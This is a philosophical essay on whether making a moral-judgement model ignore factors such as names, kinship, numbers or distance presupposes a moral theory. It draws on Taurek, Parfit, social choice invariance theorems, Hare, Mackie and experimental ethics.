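Charities often describe one named child instead of stating the number of children in need, because they expect people to donate more. The tendency to care more about a particular victim than about unspecified ones is called the identifiable victim effect. The effect is hard to isolate because a name and a photograph also convey information about the child. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, therefore settled which person would be the victim without telling participants anything about that person, and found that this alone made participants care more.

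*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) used field experiments to test whether teaching people about the identifiable victim effect would correct it. People who learned about the effect gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones, so total giving fell.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is small at best. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley put the average correlation between identification and helping at about 0.05. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) ran a preregistered replication of the 2007 work by Small and colleagues and found no support for the effect. Their estimate of partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in giving that identification explains, was .000 (95 per cent confidence interval .000 to .003). A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to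 a share of 0.0025, which lies inside that interval, so the replication is compatible with no effect and with one as small as the meta-analysis reported. A designer should measure the effect in her own labels before she tries to remove it.

Whether identification should matter is a separate question. Suppose a mining company can afford either to rescue one trapped miner or to install equipment that lowers the risk of death for 1,000 other miners from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The equipment would prevent two deaths on average. Johann Frick has defended the view that we should justify a policy to each person in terms of the chances that person faces beforehand. On this view, the trapped miner can complain that he will certainly die without rescue, whereas each of the others can complain only about an extra risk of 0.2 per cent, which gives us a reason to rescue him. In 2001, Tony Hope considered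 six reasons for giving identifiable patients priority in health care and rejected them all. The deaths the equipment would prevent are no less bad just because nobody can yet say who would die.

The designer can use an invariance constraint to exclude names and photographs without deciding between Frick and Hope. If her paired cases replace the trapped miner's name with "a miner", he is still certain to die without a rescue, so Frick's reason still applies. The constraint would favor Hope's view only if the paired cases also varied the distribution of risk, making the model ignore whether a risk falls on one person or is spread over a thousand.

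### Taurek and Parfit on numbers

Taurek argues that the number of people we can save should not count in itself. He imagines having just enough of a drug to save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five others, who each need a fifth. Most people think he should save the five if all six are strangers.

His first argument is about friendship.

1. If David is someone I know and like, I may give him the drug.
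2. If I were obliged to save the five, merely liking David would not release me from the obligation. It would not release me if the five had a contract with me for the drug.
3. So I am not obliged to save the five, even when David is a stranger.

Taurek's second argument supposes that the drug belongs to David. David may keep it, and the five would wrong him if they took it by force. Taurek thinks that anyone else who has the drug may likewise give it to David, unless they have a special obligation to the five.

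Both arguments rest on a claim about losses. If David dies, he loses as much as any of the five would. None of the five would lose more because the other four died too, so nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek compares this to minor headaches, which don't add up to a migraine for anyone, however many people have them. He would save five valuable objects from a fire instead of one because he cares about their total value, but with people he cares about what each stands to lose. If he had no special concern for any of the six, he would toss a coin to give each a 50 per cent chance of survival, and he would do the same with fifty people instead of five.

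Parfit replies to the friendship argument that our permissions may be agent-relative. If we love David, his death would be a terrible loss to us, and that loss might release us from an obligation to save the five. When all six are strangers, we would suffer no such loss, so the obligation stands. The same reply works when David owns the drug, because he may be permitted to prioritize his own life even if not everyone else is permitted to prioritize it.

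Parfit also defends adding up losses. I could decide that fifty headaches over my life would be worse for me than one migraine, because I would suffer more in total. Parfit says there is about as much suffering if fifty people each have one of those headaches, even though no one person feels all of it. He allows that we might still want to prevent one person's agony rather than any number of minor pains. We could explain this by giving priority to whoever would be worst off, or by saying that meeting the most urgent claim does not always prevent the worst outcome. Neither explanation requires us to ignore numbers when the harms are equal.

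Parfit ends "Innumerate Ethics" by appealing to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek also appeals to equal concern for each person, but he thinks it supports giving each person an equal chance of being saved. So a designer can't settle whether the model should count numbers just by asking it to treat people equally.

I find Parfit's reply to the friendship argument convincing, but Taurek has a better account of public rescues than his critics might expect.

 

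Suppose that when a volcano erupts, five of six islanders will be in the north and one in the south, and that the six agree on an evacuation policy before they know who will be where. If each is equally likely to be the one in the south, saving the larger group gives everyone a 5 in 6 chance of rescue, whereas a coin toss gives everyone 1 in 2. All six have reason to choose the first policy, even if none of them thinks five deaths are worse than one. The argument fails if one of them already lives alone in the south, because saving the larger group then gives her no chance. Taurek accepts that she could reasonably object.

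A model that ignores numbers goes further than Taurek, who limits his claim to choices between entirely separate groups and concedes in a footnote that overlapping groups cause complications. Suppose a boat can take either five people from a rock or the same five and a sixth, with no downside to taking the sixth. A score that is counterfactually invariant to the number saved must be the same for both options, so the model would not rank saving the sixth person above leaving them behind, a result hardly anyone would accept.

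Limiting the constraint to separate groups doesn't fully solve the problem. *Don’t Count on Taurek* argues that refusing to count numbers leads to inconsistent choices, and this can happen in a model that gives each option a single score. If the model tosses a coin between David and the five, their scores must be equal, and the same is true if it tosses a coin between David and the six. The five and the six then have the same score, so the sixth person again makes no difference. Taurek can deny that tossing a coin means two outcomes are equally good, but a model that chooses by comparing single scores cannot represent that denial.

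### Why a constraint cannot make judges count

Designers are more likely to worry that judges pay too little attention to numbers. In a 1993 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Other surveys have found that the amount people say they would pay rises with the number at stake. Willingness to pay for birds is also only indirect evidence about moral judgements of rescues.

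The curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models show a milder form of the same pattern. Utility still rises with the number of lives, but logarithmically, so each additional life adds less. Going from 1 life to 2 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

An invariance constraint cannot correct judges' insensitivity to numbers. Suppose judges approve of an expensive rescue 50 per cent of the time, whether it saves 10 people or 1,000. A model that fits their labels returns 0.5 for both. The constraint can only require two outputs to be the same, and these already are. A designer can use it to remove a response to kinship that she thinks judges should not have, but she cannot use it to add a response to numbers that she thinks they should have.

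There is one complication, which is that another factor may be hiding a response to numbers. Suppose vivid descriptions and larger numbers each raise approval by 10 points:

| | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 40% | 50% |
| 1,000 people | 50% | 60% |

If the dataset contains only vivid stories about 10 people and plain reports about 1,000, approval is 50 per cent for both, and the judges seem not to care about numbers. If the designer collects labels for the two missing combinations and averages over the descriptions, approval is 45 per cent for 10 people and 55 per cent for 1,000. Copying the existing labels onto rewritten cases would leave both at 50. So removing the influence of vividness can reveal a response to numbers only if the judges have one and the data records it.

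The drop in giving that Small and colleagues reported would be a human example of the same asymmetry, since their participants lost sympathy for identified victims without gaining any for statistical ones. The failed replication makes this weak support, because if identification has no effect, the lesson had no effect to remove. The limit on invariance constraints follows from their definition and does not depend on this evidence.

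To make the model count numbers, the designer has to add a requirement of her own. A weak one, which almost everyone would accept, is that the score rises when the boat takes an extra person without making anyone worse off. A stronger one is that the model saves five strangers instead of one, and choosing it means siding with Parfit against Taurek. She also has to decide how fast the score should rise with the number of people saved. Suppose saving the brother is worth 1.5 and saving one stranger is worth 1. If the value is proportional to the number of strangers, two are worth 2, and the woman should save them. If it rises with the square root of that number, two are worth about 1.41, and she should save her brother.

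## A formal result in which the exclusions select the theory

Whether the woman in the boat should save her brother depended on whether the value of a rescue rises in proportion to the number of people saved or to the square root of that number. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one ranking of outcomes, contains theorems about choosing between such ways of valuing outcomes. These theorems appear to support the strong form of the objection, which holds that choosing what a ranking ignores also determines the moral theory behind it.

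### Describing a principle by what it ignores

In *Information and invariance in normative choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1986) proposes understanding a principle by the information it uses and the information it "rules out". Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the total of everyone's welfare, so it ignores how that total is divided and whether anyone broke a promise to produce it. A theory that entitles people to whatever they acquired fairly needs information about the past. In 1979 Sen criticised welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the people in it, for leaving out too much.

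*On Weights and Measures* (Sen 1977) describes information as "inadmissible" when a condition makes the evaluation invariant to it. Counterfactual invariance has the same mathematical structure, but it applies to a model that returns a verdict on one case. In social choice theory, the rule takes a table of everyone's welfare under every option and ranks the options. An invariance requirement specifies which changes to the numbers in the table must leave the ranking unchanged.

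Suppose two people would have welfare (1, 9) under option x and (4, 5) under option y. One rule ranks the options by total welfare, and another ranks them by the welfare of the worst-off person.

| Numbers | x | y | Better by sum | Better by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 9) | (4, 5) | x, 10 to 9 | y, 4 to 1 |
| 10 added to the first person's scale | (11, 9) | (14, 5) | x, 20 to 19 | x, 9 to 5 |
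| Square roots of the original | (1, 3) | (2, 2.24) | y, 4.24 to 4 | y, 2 to 1 |

Adding 10 to the first person's scale raises both totals equally, so the sum still ranks x first. But the second person is now the worst off in both options, so the minimum switches to x. Taking square roots of the four original numbers instead keeps them in the same order, so the minimum still ranks y first. But in moving from x to y, the first person originally gained 3 and the second lost 4, whereas after the square roots the first gains 1 and the second loses 0.76, so the sum switches to y.

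Someone might require either kind of invariance without a moral reason. If we can compare people's gains but cannot tell whether one person is worse off than another, the zero on each person's scale is arbitrary, and the ranking shouldn't depend on it. If we can tell who is worse off but not by how much, the ranking shouldn't change when we rescale welfare in a way that preserves the order of people's levels. Yet the first requirement rules out the minimum rule, and the second rules out the sum.

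### The theorems

In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, the economists d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) proved that these requirements can select a theory as well as eliminate a rival. They assume a finite number of people, at least three options, and a rule that ranks the options completely and consistently for every possible table of welfare numbers. They also assume the following axioms:

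| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two options depends only on people's welfare in those two. |
| Strong Pareto | If everyone is at least as well off in x as in y, x is at least as good. If someone is also better off, x is better. |
| Anonymity | Exchanging people's welfare numbers throughout the table leaves the ranking the same. |
| Separability | People who are indifferent between all the options cannot affect the ranking, however well or badly off they are. |
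| Minimal equity | The rule is not leximax. |

Leximin is the minimum rule with a way to break ties. It compares the worst-off people in the two options, then the second worst-off if the worst-off are equal, and so on upwards. Leximax starts from the best-off and works down.

The two invariance requirements say that the ranking must stay the same when every person i's numbers change in one of these ways:

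- Origin invariance: u_i becomes a_i + b·u_i, where a_i can differ between people and b is a positive number that is the same for everyone.
- Order invariance: u_i becomes φ(u_i), where φ is any strictly increasing function, the same for everyone.

The results are then:

1. Utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and origin invariance.
2. Leximin and leximax are the only rules that satisfy independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and order invariance.
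3. Adding minimal equity to the second list leaves only leximin.

Utilitarianism also satisfies separability and minimal equity. So we can give both theories the same five axioms, and which one follows depends only on the invariance requirement.

The proof for utilitarianism, which d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted from the mathematician John Milnor, can be applied to the example. We first compare (1, 9) with (4, 6), which has the same total. Origin invariance lets us subtract 1 from the first person's number in both options and 6 from the second person's, leaving (0, 3) and (3, 0). These differ only in who gets the 3, so anonymity, together with independence and strong Pareto, makes them equally good. Then (1, 9) and (4, 6) are equally good too. Since (4, 6) is better than (4, 5) by strong Pareto, (1, 9) is also better than (4, 5). The option with the larger total is therefore better, although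 we never assumed that totals matter.

Order invariance has a more extreme consequence, because an increasing function can turn 1, 4, 5 and 9 into 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1,000. Whoever wins in the choice between (1, 9) and (4, 5) must also win in the choice between (1, 1,000) and (1.01, 1.02). So either the worse-off person wins every such conflict, however little she gains and however much the other person loses, or the better-off person wins every one.

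Separability extends this to larger groups. Without it, a rule for three people could start by comparing how well off the middle person is in each option. Suppose two of the people have 1 and 9 in x, and 4 and 5 in y. If the third person has 0 in both options, the middle person has 1 in x and 4 in y, so y wins. If the third person has 10 in both options instead, the middle person has 9 in x and 5 in y, so x wins. The ranking changes even though the choice between x and y makes no difference to the third person in either case.

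### What the other axioms contribute

Order invariance cannot determine whether to start from the worst-off or the best-off. D'Aspremont and Gevers remove leximax with an axiom that says the rule is not leximax, and remark that it "requires no comments". The axiom is a moral premise, though one that hardly anyone would object to, and it excludes no information.

Strong Pareto has a similar role in the utilitarian result. Suppose we weaken it to say only that two options tie when everyone is equally well off in both. The argument about equal totals still works, so only totals can count, and the invariance requirement means a rule must treat every difference in totals alike. The exclusions then leave three possible rules: prefer the larger total, prefer the smaller one, or declare every pair of options a tie.

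The choice of invariance requirement can also be challenged. Eric Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls the informational basis of the utilitarian result "somewhat arbitrary", because it permits comparisons of gains between people but not of levels. He uses a weaker requirement, that the ranking stay the same when every person's number u is replaced by a + b·u, with the same a and b for everyone. Doubling the numbers in the example and adding 10 gives (12, 28) and (18, 20). The sum still ranks x first and the minimum still ranks y first, so this requirement eliminates neither rule.

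We then need other axioms to choose between utilitarianism and leximin. Maskin proves that independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and his invariance requirement yield utilitarianism if we add continuity, which prevents tiny changes in welfare from making the ranking jump. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks (4, 9) above (4, 4) but below (4.001, 4.001), and the same holds for any improvement over 4, however small. If we replace continuity with an equity axiom, on which the worse-off person prevails whenever only two people's interests conflict, we get leximin.

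D'Aspremont and Gevers use an argument from the economist Peter Hammond to show that that equity axiom, together with independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, yields leximin without any invariance requirement. Here a direct moral premise about whose interests prevail selects the theory. D'Aspremont and Gevers also conclude that, once we allow comparisons between people, the requirement Maskin uses is the only natural one. This weakens the claim that the exclusions select the theory, because under that requirement the disagreement is between continuity and equity.

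Even Maskin's requirement has moral content. He mentions Sen's suggestion that there may be a level of welfare below which misery dominates. A ranking that stays the same when everyone's numbers rise by 10 cannot give such a level special importance.

In a later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) give a result with a third outcome. They keep strong Pareto, continuity, anonymity and a ranking that depends only on people's welfare numbers. If the ranking ignores where zero falls on each person's scale, it must again compare sums. If it instead ignores each person's unit of measurement, and all the numbers are positive, it must compare products, and option y wins by 20 to 9.

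A ranking can also ignore too much. If it uses only each person's own ordering of the options, with no comparison between people, then independence and strong Pareto leave only dictatorship, where one person's strict preference always prevails. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. If a ranking of lists of welfare numbers ignores the same information and must also be anonymous, it has to rank all the lists as equally good, much as the model that ignored both kinship and numbers had to toss a coin between the rocks.

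### Pareto and anonymity as exclusions

Two of the axioms that look like background also exclude a great deal. Under strong Pareto, two outcomes tie if each person is equally well off in both, even if someone broke a promise to bring one about. Pushing a man off a footbridge and diverting a trolley onto him also tie if each person's welfare is the same either way. The theorems therefore choose among theories that already ignore most of the differences that matter to a deontologist. The economist Fleurbaey accordingly extends Sen's analysis, treating irrelevant alternatives, unconcerned people and features other than welfare as further information that a ranking may use or ignore.

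Anonymity excludes information about which person is which. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) argue that equity seems to require it, because under a dictatorship only a person's name explains his privilege. But a name can also indicate a relationship. Suppose the first person in the example is the evaluator's brother. If we drop anonymity from the later result about sums, people can have different weights. With weight w for the brother and 1 for the stranger, x scores w + 9 and y scores 4w + 5, so y is better whenever w is greater than 4/3. The remaining axioms don't determine w. Anonymity sets it to 1, which is the impartialist's answer to the question about kinship.

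Anonymity and strong Pareto together also imply an answer to Taurek's question of whether the numbers should count. Anonymity implies that saving only David is as good as saving only one of the five, and strong Pareto implies that saving the other four as well is better. So Taurek would not see anonymity as a neutral starting point.

### Labels in place of axioms

D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) note that we can also read the theory as describing how people actually judge, since most people sometimes judge outcomes as an impartial observer would. We can then ask what happens when labels replace some of the axioms.

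Suppose a designer trains a model on judgements about pairs of options, x and y, for two people. The model receives the four welfare numbers and returns the probability that x is better. She makes it exactly invariant to exchanging the two people's numbers within either option, and imposes origin invariance. The output can then depend only on which total is larger. The labels can determine only one number, the probability p that the option with the larger total is better.

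If 80 per cent of judges choose (4, 5) over (1, 9), the model can match them only by setting p to 0.2. It will then also choose (4, 5) over (5, 5) with probability 0.8, although the first person is worse off and nobody gains. If the data also includes cases like the second, where nearly all judges choose the larger total, no value of p fits both. The designer would see the poor fit but could not tell from the theorem whether the judges or the constraint is at fault.

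With order invariance, the labels determine whether the worse-off or the better-off person should prevail. This improves on an axiom that rules out leximax. But if the model gives 0.8 for (4, 5) over (1, 9), it must also give 0.8 for (1.01, 1.02) over (1, 1,000), whatever the judges think of that choice. In a setting this small, almost all of the formal result carries over.

The result applies less well to a model trained on stories. The proofs need exact invariance across every possible table of numbers, including tables no judge has seen, whereas a penalty usually reduces the model's response to excluded information without eliminating it. Stories also don't come with welfare numbers. D'Aspremont and Gevers call choosing the numbers "the most difficult task", after which a computer can usually do the rest. If 1, 9, 4 and 5 are incomes, and welfare is the square root of income, a utilitarian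 should choose y. Two utilitarians can therefore disagree about the case because they convert income into welfare differently. Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, derives utilitarianism without assuming that anyone has measured welfare beforehand, so the lack of welfare numbers may not be an obstacle in principle, but a designer who uses a welfare score still has to get it from somewhere.

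The most important difference is what gets excluded. Origin and order invariance concern how we measure and compare welfare. Kinship, race and nationality are facts about who the people are, so a constraint that removes them resembles anonymity. The sum, the product, leximin and leximax all satisfy anonymity. A designer who makes her model ignore kinship makes a substantive moral decision by setting w to 1, but she has not chosen between these theories.

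But she could choose between them by accident. Suppose she subtracts each person's average across the two options before training, to make people's scores comparable. The first person's 1 and 4 become −1.5 and 1.5, and the second person's 9 and 5 become 2 and −2. The model can still compare the gains, but the scores no longer show who was worse off to begin with, so the model cannot learn to give that person priority even if every judge does.

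## The case that some exclusions presuppose very little

Someone who thinks some exclusions presuppose very little can grant that every exclusion rests on a judgement about relevance, and reply that some of these judgements are so weak that a Kantian, a utilitarian and an egoist could all accept them. For example, a designer might make her model ignore whether judges read a case first or second in a questionnaire. No familiar moral theory makes whether breaking a promise is right depend on that order. She would presuppose more if she gave a brother no more weight than a stranger, because that takes a side in a long dispute about partiality.

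### From thin exclusions to thick ones

One rough measure of how much an exclusion presupposes is how many moral theories would have to change a verdict to comply with it. An exclusion is thin if almost none would have to, and thick if many would.

| What the model ignores | What the designer assumes | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| The order of cases, or the choice between equivalent wordings | The verdict is about the act, not about how a judge came to read about it | Almost nobody |
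| Which individual is which | A bare difference of identity cannot make an act right | Someone who claims a privilege just for being himself |
| Race, sex, wealth or status | These qualities don't matter in the cases at hand | Racists and elitists, but also some defenders of affirmative action |
| Kinship | Being someone's relative is not in itself a reason to favour them | Anyone who thinks that family ties are such reasons |
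| Whose tastes and ideals are at stake | No ideal counts for more because it is the correct one | Many people who think their own ideal is correct |

In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, the philosophers Kumar and May (2019) treat the order and wording of questions as plainly morally irrelevant. Two questionnaires that differ only in order describe the same acts, and an act doesn't become wrong because somebody read about it after another story. A relativist can accept this too because, as Kumar and May point out, even if moral truth depends on people's responses, a plausible account of it has to leave room for mistakes.

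A designer who wants a model to ignore wording has to decide which phrases are equivalent. "She let him die" and "she killed him" can describe the same event, such as switching off a ventilator, but many moral theories treat killing as worse than letting die. If the designer treated the two phrases as stylistic variants, that would remove the distinction.

### Hare on names

The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that moral judgements are universalisable. If you say that Ann ought to keep her promise, you commit yourself to saying the same of anyone in a situation with the same universal features. A mere difference of identity between two people isn't relevant (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Richard Mervyn Hare*). In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) calls universalisability a logical thesis and says that nothing substantially moral follows from it.

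In Hare's best-known example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison debtors who don't pay. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he relies on a principle that would also have C imprison him. B can accept both imprisonments or stop saying that he ought to imprison A. Universalisability only rules out endorsing A's imprisonment while exempting himself. Hare expects B to stop because he doesn't want to go to prison, which is a fact about what B wants and not about the logic of "ought".

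A rule can meet the requirement and still be narrow and detailed. Hare distinguished a universal rule, which mentions no individuals, from a general one, which covers a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "always tell the truth", but just as universal. Pettit (2000) notes in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* that the circumstances in a universal rule can even be so specific that nobody else is ever likely to face them.

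A designer can write the ban on names as a condition on her model:

f(π(X)) = f(X) for every renaming π.

Here π exchanges people's names throughout the description X. If Dan breaks a promise so that he can drive his brother Tom to the doctor, the model must return the same verdict when Tom does so for his brother Dan. But exchanging names doesn't turn a brother into a stranger, so the model can fully satisfy the condition and still keep the full 30-point gap in the promise case. The condition excludes a rule that promises may be broken for Tom in particular, but allows a rule that anyone may break such a promise for a brother.

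Requiring a model's judgments to stay the same when people are renamed is weaker than the anonymity axiom in the theorems about welfare, which rules out giving a brother extra weight. Renaming people preserves their family ties, so the model can still give a brother extra weight.

In practice the designer has to use names that convey nothing except which person is meant, or use letters instead. Replacing "Dan" with "Fatima" also changes what a reader infers about the person's sex and perhaps religion, so a model that ignores the swap ignores those as well.

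### Why "my" is not a name

In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire from which he could rescue either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. He would save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were his own mother, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my" that could change this. Banning names doesn't settle this question, because "my mother" refers to a different woman for each speaker, so a rule favoring one's own mother names nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes how Brad Hooker separates what a rule requires from how it is applied. A rule that parents must look after their own children requires partiality, but an official can apply it impartially by holding every parent to it, including his friends.

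Egoism survives for a similar reason. Mackie argues in *Sidgwick's Pessimism* (1976) that universalising "good for" does not refute an egoist, who can say that his happiness is good for him and accept that others can say the same of theirs. He is open to refutation only if he claims that his happiness is objectively good, without adding for whom.

Pettit thinks that passing the test leaves partial rules with a drawback. If you judge an act right, he argues, you have a reason to prefer that it happens. So if it is right for any parent to look after their own children, you have a reason to prefer that parents everywhere do so. But a mother who could get hundreds of negligent parents to reform by campaigning all day and neglecting her own children would satisfy that preference better by breaking the rule. To avoid this result, Pettit says, a defender of the rule must take "right" to mean right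 relative to the person who acts, so that it gives only that person a reason. He considers this drawback substantial but not absolutely prohibitive. The difficulty also depends on his premise that judging an act right gives you a reason to prefer that it happens, and the renaming condition does not include that premise. A model can approve of each parent who looks after her own child without ranking worlds by how many parents do so.

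Hare later derived much more from universalisability. By 1981 he held that anyone who asks what ought to be done must imagine occupying every position in the situation and give each occupant's preferences the same weight as her own. The result is a form of utilitarianism that maximises the satisfaction of preferences. If this followed from the ban on names alone, even the exclusions that presuppose least would lead to one of the most substantive moral theories. But even Singer (1990), who tries to rescue Hare's conclusion in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, concedes to Mackie that analysing the meanings of words cannot compel anyone to become a utilitarian. The renaming condition also does not involve preferences, so a designer who wanted Hare's later theory would have to add a rule for weighing them.

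### Mackie's three stages

The ban on names presupposes little, but this also makes it weak. A racist who says that everyone of his race should be rescued first has named no one, so his rule passes. J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) distinguishes three stages of universalisation, and the ban on names is only the first. The blog post *J.L. Mackie's Shmoral Realism* (Atheist Ethicist, 2016) quotes his account of the other two.

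The second stage requires a person to be willing to keep applying their rule if people's qualities, resources and social positions changed, even in ways that could never happen. A racist must ask whether he would still accept his rule if he belonged to the other race. Most racists presumably would not, though Hare allowed for a "fanatic" who would accept even his own ruin for the sake of an ideal. But an old patient might sincerely accept a rule that gives a kidney to someone younger. The second stage tests rules by what people would accept, and doesn't produce a ready list of qualities for a model to ignore.

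At the third stage, you also take account of other people's actual tastes and ideals, including those hostile to your own, and look for an acceptable compromise. Suppose judges approve of a woman who breaks a promise in order to attend a service of their own religion, but not of one who breaks it to attend another religion's. A designer could make the model ignore which religion it is. A judge who thinks one religion is true and the other an insult to God would think this exclusion removes the most important fact in the story.

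Mackie saw that belief in objective values supports the second stage, because it is awkward to claim that a difference objectively matters while admitting that it would not seem relevant to someone in another position. But the same belief tends to undermine the third stage, because people who think their ideals are objectively valid easily conclude that they may disregard rival ones.

None of the three stages requires a model to ignore kinship. Someone can accept "everyone may favour their own relatives" even when she imagines herself as the stranger left on the rock. A compromise between everyone's actual concerns would probably include a permission like this, since so many people want it. So a designer can't justify excluding kinship just by saying that morality is universal.

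### The same verdict, but not which one

Kumar and May offer an argument that needs only a thin exclusion and an experiment. Kumar had developed an earlier version with Richmond Campbell. In outline:

1. Some difference D is the main basis for a person's different verdicts on two similar cases.
2. D is morally irrelevant.
3. So the person is unjustified in holding one or both of the verdicts.

Kumar and May illustrate this with a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues, which found that parole judges granted about 65 per cent of applications after a meal and almost none just before one. They argue that the finding, if it holds up, shows only that judges should treat similar applicants alike. Commentators often infer that hungry judges are too harsh, but Kumar and May reply that judges might equally be too lenient after eating. They add that one study is not enough to establish the first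 premise.

The argument works only if the second premise is more plausible than the verdicts it challenges. It easily is for thin factors such as hunger or the order of cases. But for a thick factor such as kinship, a judge may be more confident that a woman is permitted to rescue her brother than that kinship never matters. In that case, she should reject the premise and keep her verdicts.

Königs (2020) explains in *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors* why we cannot use the argument to tell which verdict is mistaken. Whenever two verdicts differ because of an irrelevant factor, both depend on it. If people condemn one killing because the agent pushes the victim, they also approve of the other because he uses a switch instead.

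This supports the second view, since a designer can require equal treatment without having decided what the treatment should be. But a model has to return some number, and that number depends on the mix of cases in the data, as with the copied labels in the promise case.

Suppose judges approve of a kind of act at a rate of 0.8 when it benefits a relative and 0.4 when it benefits a stranger. The designer requires one answer, c, for both. If a share p of the cases involve relatives, training with squared error minimises

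p(c − 0.8)² + (1 − p)(c − 0.4)².

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives

c = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p),

which is the average approval, weighted by how common each kind of case is. If 80 per cent of the cases involve relatives, c is 0.72, and if 20 per cent do, it is 0.48. When the model permits whatever scores above 0.5, the first dataset makes the act permissible for everyone and the second makes it permissible for no one. The judges' opinions are identical in both. The switch happens when relatives make up a quarter of the data.

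Another technical choice, how error is measured, can change the verdict. Suppose the dataset records the average approval for each case, and training minimises the absolute error instead of the squared error. The best single answer is then the average approval for the more common kind of case. With 30 per cent relatives, squared error gives 0.52, so the act is permitted, whereas absolute error gives 0.4, so it is forbidden.

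### Has the moral choice only moved?

A critic can reply that the designer has only moved the moral choice into the composition of her data. There is much truth in this. Without the constraint, a flexible model with enough examples of both kinds would return 0.8 and 0.4 whichever dataset she used, so the mix matters only because of the constraint. Choosing a less morally loaded factor doesn't help. If approval were 0.8 for a case that judges read first and 0.4 for the same case read second, she could randomise the order and get 0.6, but nothing about the act makes an even split correct.

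Matching the data to real life is not neutral. People probably drive relatives to medical appointments more often than they drive strangers, so training on a realistic dataset would extend to strangers most of the leniency that judges showed towards relatives. There may be other reasons to be lenient about strangers, but the rarity of such lifts can't justify it.

But the reply doesn't show that the exclusion alone determined the verdict. The exclusion and the judges together limit the answer to between 0.4 and 0.8, and where it falls in that range depends on the mix. If approval had been 0.8 and 0.6, every mix would have permitted the act. The designer can therefore check whether the verdict changes across all possible mixes. If it does, she can have the model withhold judgement, which is also what Kumar and May think people should do when they discover that the grounds for a belief are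 bad. Software that has to send an ambulance to one of two addresses can't withhold judgement, so somebody must decide which verdict to reject, and needs a moral reason for the decision.

### The drowning child

Sometimes that reason is easy to find. Singer argued in 1972 that if we must rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond, we must also help children starving in distant countries. In an invented example, 95 per cent of judges say we must rescue the child in the pond and 30 per cent say we must help the distant child. If nine-tenths of the cases in the dataset concern distant children, a model that ignores distance and minimises squared error will return 0.365 for both. With a cutoff of 0.5, it will classify rescuing the child in the pond as not required.

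Königs suggests that Singer's may be a successful argument from moral irrelevance because no one would want to resolve the conflict by giving up the verdict about the pond. The designer can keep that verdict and change the other. She then relies on a case verdict as well as a relevance judgement, but utilitarians, Kantians and most people with no theory share that verdict. Philosophers disagree about whether a case verdict or a general principle should prevail when the two conflict, but here she only needs to compare two case verdicts.

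She also has to be right that distance explains the difference. Experiments by Jay Musen suggested that it does. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann reported in 2013 that the apparent effect came from other things that vary with distance, such as how directly people learn of the need, whether the victim belongs to their group and how effective their help would be. Greene answered that at least some of these are morally irrelevant too. But almost any moral theory counts effectiveness as relevant, so paired cases about near and distant children should give the rescuer the same chance of success.

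Distance from the rescuer is a relation, like kinship, so a ban on naming places would still allow the rule "help those near you", just as a ban on naming people still allows "help your own family". Excluding distance presupposes less than excluding kinship only because far fewer people think distance matters in itself. Yet someone who agrees that it doesn't matter, and who would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, may find that she has accepted a duty to distant strangers that she had always denied.

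## The case that irrelevance can be learned from the judges themselves

One person can hold all the beliefs that conflict in the drowning-child argument. On the third view, a designer can use such conflicts. She asks the judges which factors are relevant as well as how they would decide each case, and makes the model ignore a factor only where the judges say it should not have influenced them. Her own moral views then need not decide which factors the model ignores.

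### What people say should count

Rachel Freedman, Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues tried part of this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), they first asked people which characteristics of patients it is acceptable to use in setting priorities. The answers helped to decide what the algorithm could take into account. They then had people choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking and other health problems, and used the choices to estimate how much priority each type of patient should get.

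In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked 238 students at a Californian university whether each of eight facts about a victim should influence a decision to harm that person for a greater good. The students answered yes or no for each fact.

| Fact about the victim | Should not count | Should count |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 92% | 8% |
| Race | 87% | 13% |
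| Nationality | 87% | 13% |
| Gender | 80% | 20% |
| Health | 51% | 49% |
| Social distance from the respondent | 46% | 54% |
| Age | 38% | 62% |

The eighth was weight, which 90 per cent rejected. The answers did not reliably vary with the students' politics. A designer who took her list from these students would exclude race and nationality, but she would have no mandate to exclude kinship, because a small majority thought that social distance, the nearest item to it, should count.

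Such answers are useful only if people understand the question. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked people in Britain whether particular facts count for or against an act in trolley cases. In his first experiment, about a quarter of the participants did not agree that the death of an innocent bystander counts against pushing him. In another, 204 people each answered questions about two cases, and between 17 and 20 per cent gave weight to a fact in one case but not in the other.

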